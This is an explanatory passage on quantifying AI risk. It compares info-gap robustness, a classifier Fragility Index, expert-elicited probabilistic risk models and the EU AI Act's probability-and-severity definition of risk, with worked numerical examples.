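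The option that is best if the estimate is right isn't always the most robust. Suppose a company expects an AI agent to make 10 costly mistakes a month. Without human review, each costs $1,000. Review costs $9,000 a month and cuts the cost of each mistake to $300. If the estimate is right, the company would pay $10,000 a month without review and $12,000 with it. The table shows how far the number of mistakes could exceed the estimate before the company goes over budget.

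| Monthly budget | Without review | With review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $11,000 | 10% | over budget already |
| $12,000 | 20% | 0% |
| $15,000 | 50% | 100% |
| $20,000 | 100% | 267% |

If the company can afford more than about $12,900 a month, review is more robust, though it costs more if the estimate is right. Loosening the requirement never reduces the room for error. Ben-Haim recommends choosing the option that meets an acceptable requirement over the widest range of errors, rather than the one with the best expected result.

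### What if the estimate is worthless?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap examines only values near the estimate. Ben-Haim intends the method for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess and the true value could be far from it. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a local version of an older rule, maximin, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

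Suppose a company expects its longest tasks to take 4 hours, but they could take up to 40. Agent C works correctly on tasks of up to 6.7 hours and deletes data on all longer ones. Agent D deletes data on tasks of 5 to 6 hours and passes anything longer to a person. Agent C has the higher info-gap robustness, 67% compared with 25% for agent D, even though it deletes data over most of the range of possible task lengths and agent D does so over only a small part of it.

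Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires the analyst to know how bad the worst case could be, whereas the info-gap ranges have no known upper limit. The method measures how much error each option tolerates, which doesn't require assuming that the truth is close to the estimate. The decision-maker then has to judge whether that tolerance is enough. She starts from the estimate because she needs a starting point and it is the best information she has.

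The reply is right that the method needs no worst case, but this doesn't help with agents C and D. The analysis of agent D stops at its first failure, so nothing that happens beyond 5 hours can affect the result. Testing both agents over the whole range would fix this.

The objection matters much less when each system fails at every stress above a single breaking point. The system with the higher breaking point then has the higher robustness, even if the estimate is worthless. But the size of the robustness still depends on the estimate. The tank's robustness would be 568% if the estimated shaking were 0.05 g, and the tank would already be too weak if the estimate were 0.40 g. A regulator can therefore use info-gap robustness to compare two such systems, but needs a reasonable estimate to decide whether either is good enough.

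To judge whether 67% is enough, she would have to consider how wrong such estimates have been before. It would be far too little for forecasts of rare language-model behaviour, where Jones and colleagues found an average error of a factor of about 50. This means judging how likely large errors are, so she would still need probability to interpret the result.

### The Fragility Index for classifiers

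*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* applies a related idea to classifiers. Its Fragility Index measures how quickly a classifier's performance can deteriorate as the people it is used on differ more from the test sample.

Suppose a classifier gives each patient a probability of having heart disease. For a pair consisting of one sick and one healthy patient, the ranking error is

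ε = probability given to the healthy patient − probability given to the sick patient

It is positive when the classifier ranks the pair the wrong way round, and large when it does so confidently. The evaluator sets a target τ for the average error, usually 0. Let Q̂ be the distribution of pairs in the sample, Q any other distribution, and D(Q, Q̂) a measure of how far apart they are. The index is the smallest k for which

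average ε under Q ≤ τ + k × D(Q, Q̂), for every Q

A low index means that the average error can grow only slowly as the population changes. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the index is normally the value of k that solves

k × ln(average of exp(ε/k)) = τ

where the average is over the pairs in the sample. The exponential makes one large error count for much more than several small ones. The researchers illustrate this with two classifiers, each tested on two sick and two healthy people.

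| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities for the sick | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Probabilities for the healthy | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75% | 75% |
| Ranking errors | −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, +0.1 | −0.8, −0.5, −0.1, +0.2 |
| Fragility Index | 0.073 | 0.163 |

Both classifiers rank one pair wrongly, but classifier B's error is twice as large, and its index is more than twice as high. For classifier A, the wrongly ranked pair accounts for 98% of the sum of the exponentials.

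The index also limits how common large errors can be in the sample. With a target of 0, the share of pairs with an error of at least θ is no more than exp(−θ/index). For θ = 0.5, the limit is 0.1% of pairs for classifier A and 4.7% for classifier B.

The researchers also developed ways of training classifiers to have a low index, and tried these methods on 918 patient records. They trained the classifiers on half the records, some of them deliberately mislabelled, and tested them on the other half. The new classifiers were about as accurate as conventionally trained ones and generally had a lower index.

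The researchers then simulated a clinic that accepts the classifier's verdict when it is confident and otherwise pays a doctor to review the case. A review cost 1 unit, a false alarm 4 to 12 units, and a missed illness 2 to 10 times as much as a false alarm. With 20% of the training labels wrong, one of the two new classifiers had the lowest average cost at almost every combination of these costs. This is better evidence for the index than a lower index value would be, since it shows a benefit doctors and patients would care about. But to calculate the average cost, the researchers needed the proportion of sick patients and the cost of each error, which are the inputs to an ordinary risk calculation.

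The results on medical images were more mixed. The new method had a lower index on eight of nine sets of images, but the improvement was sometimes tiny, such as from 0.0731 to 0.0729. The conventional method ranked pairs slightly better on eight of the nine sets. The new method also needed 43% more passes through the training data on average.

A developer can reduce the index without improving the classifier. If the developer moved every probability from classifier B halfway towards 0.5, the classifier would rank the patients exactly as before, but each of its ranking errors would halve and its index would fall from 0.163 to about 0.08. A classifier whose probabilities are all close to 0.5 can therefore look robust, and it would send more patients to the doctor unless the clinic adjusted its thresholds.

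The index also has a form of the weakness that Sniedovich found in info-gap. When the index uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the alternative populations contain the same pairs of patients as the sample, but in different proportions. A kind of patient missing from the sample therefore has no effect on the index, however badly the classifier would handle such patients.

### Probabilities in orders of magnitude

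Other researchers think that AI developers should estimate probabilities even when they have little data. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on **probabilistic risk assessment**, a method that became prominent in the Apollo space programme and that nuclear engineers also use. Analysts trace the paths from a hazard to a harm, and estimate how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be.

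Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the usual reliability calculations don't apply to AI. An engineer can calculate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also develop ways to fail that its designers never considered, so its probability of failure can change while it is in use.

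They therefore ask assessors for a range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, instead of a precise probability, and require them to record their evidence and assumptions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) summarises the suggested calculation as a product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

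Ranges show uncertainty better than precise guesses, but they widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose the annual probabilities are 0.1 to 1 for the capability, 0.01 to 0.1 for misuse, and 0.001 to 0.01 for harm. Their product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. For a harm of $10 billion, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $10 million a year, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to buy a $100,000 safeguard. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the product is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the range of likely values is still very wide.

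The criticism of component failure rates also applies to fragility measures, so it isn't a reason to prefer them to probabilities. If a system can fail in new ways, an old fragility curve becomes as unreliable as an old failure rate.

### Asking experts for the missing frequency

Murray and colleagues want numbers that a regulator could compare with a limit, such as the probability that AI causes more than a certain amount of cyberattack damage in a year. They calculate risk by multiplying how often a harmful sequence starts, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm it causes if it does. For cyberattacks, the frequency is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes per year. The figures in this example are invented.

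| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $80 million |

The first two rows give the demand frequency, and the third gives the fragility of the targets. Someone who measured only fragility would see that the success rate doubled but miss that the number of attempts doubled too. The objection about priorities concerns this missing information.

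The numbers come mostly from experts, in six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios. Combining the lists of attackers, targets and methods in their example gives 560 possibilities, most of which the analysts discard.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts, the steps of the attack, and the damage.
3. Estimate each number for attackers who use little or no AI, from past incidents where possible.
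4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help with each step.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discuss their answers and may revise them.
6. Draw values at random from the resulting distributions thousands of times to get a distribution of total damage.

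Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers were paying attention by giving one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the unaltered estimates are accurate.

The method may take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. Murray and colleagues also tried language models in the role of experts. The models' estimates were close to those of one of two groups of human experts, but this does not show which group was right.

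Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the total if rare attacks cause most of the damage, because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average. They recommend modelling extreme cases separately. They also treat the chance of success and the number of attackers as independent, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there could be either 100 groups that succeed 1% of the time or 300 that succeed 3% of the time, with equal probability. The averages are 200 groups and 2%, as in the table, but the expected damage without AI is $25 million instead of $20 million.

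The best argument for such estimates is that they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays the same, the modelers know they have to revise it. A warning that risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument works well for common cyberattacks, but a low estimate for a catastrophe could go unrefuted for decades even if it is wrong.

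### The probability in the EU's definition of risk

Decision-makers in the European Union can't avoid the question of probability, because Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that definitions differ even among international standards. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses essentially the same definition as the EU. ISO 31000, which covers organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and so includes opportunities.

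The EU AI Act doesn't specify what the probability of harm refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on 40% of such days or that it will rain for 40% of the day. Suppose an AI system harms someone in one interaction in 10 million and has a million interactions a day. The probability of harm is negligible per interaction, but over a year we should expect about 37 harms, and at least one is practically certain. A company that wants to report a low probability can use the per-interaction figure, so a regulator should ask for the number of interactions and calculate the figure for the year.

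The choice matters because the Act partly relies on companies to assess their own systems. A provider can avoid the high-risk classification for a system in one of the listed areas if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues report that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation that gives the lowest risk estimate.

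A company could assign a probability of zero to a harm it has never recorded. Gasiola and colleagues note that this rewards companies for collecting less data. They attribute the estimate of zero to frequentists, but frequentist statistics also provides the rule of three, which gives a higher upper bound on the probability when there is less data. If regulators required companies to report that bound, collecting less data would make their systems look worse.

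Severity is just as difficult to measure. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and freedom of expression has no obvious price. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, for example as low, medium or high. But multiplying a rank by a probability gives a result that depends on the numbers assigned to the ranks. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of causing medium harm and another a 10% chance of causing high harm. The first is riskier if low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3 (1 versus 0.3), but the second is riskier if they count as 1, 10 and 100 (5 versus 10).

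Gasiola and colleagues conclude that multiplying probability by severity doesn't fit the Act, because a terrible harm could count as a minimal risk if it were unlikely enough. In their reading, regulators should consider severity first and then probability, while also weighing the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. The ban on recognising emotions at work, for instance, has an exception for medical and safety purposes.

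This approach leaves room for fragility measures. If a regulator decides that a harm is severe enough to matter but can't estimate its probability, she can still require the company to show how much stress the system withstands. The fragility figure supplements the legal test but can't replace it, because the Act defines risk by probability and severity.

### Using both kinds of evidence

Regulators can use both guarantees and probabilities. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and report that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. They think AI developers should do the same, but warn that developers can rarely give such guarantees for models whose workings nobody fully understands.

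A limit on fragility is weaker than a guarantee because it covers only the stresses that testers tried. Developers can sometimes come closer to a guarantee by restricting what the system can do. For example, an agent with no internet connection can't attack a website directly, however fragile it is to manipulative requests.

Touzet and colleagues also caution that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. This applies to fragility figures as much as to probabilities. A buyer who is told "The agent fails at most 0.1% of the time" also needs the following information to make a decision.

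| What to ask for | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Definition of failure | The agent deletes a file it was told to keep |
| Range of stress tested | Typical customer tasks of up to 4 hours, without attackers |
| Planned exposure | 20,000 tasks a month |
| Severity | $5,000 to restore the files |
| Date of expiry | The next change of model, tools or instructions, or 90 days at most |

Suppose the figure of 0.1% comes from 3,000 test tasks without a failure, none longer than 4 hours, and 5% of the buyer's tasks take longer than that. For the 19,000 shorter tasks, she can expect at most about 19 failures a month, costing $95,000. For the 1,000 longer ones, the test sets no upper limit on failures, and if the agent failed on all of them, the cost would be $5 million. Because the longer tasks could cost her far more than the rest, she might reasonably refuse to give the agent any of them until somebody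 has tested it on tasks of that length.

The definition of failure can matter just as much. If the testers didn't count files that the agent overwrote with the wrong contents, the 0.1% doesn't measure that kind of damage. The range of stress should also include foreseeable misuse. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

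The buyer should also ask the developer to promise advance notice of changes, since otherwise she won't know when the figure no longer applies.
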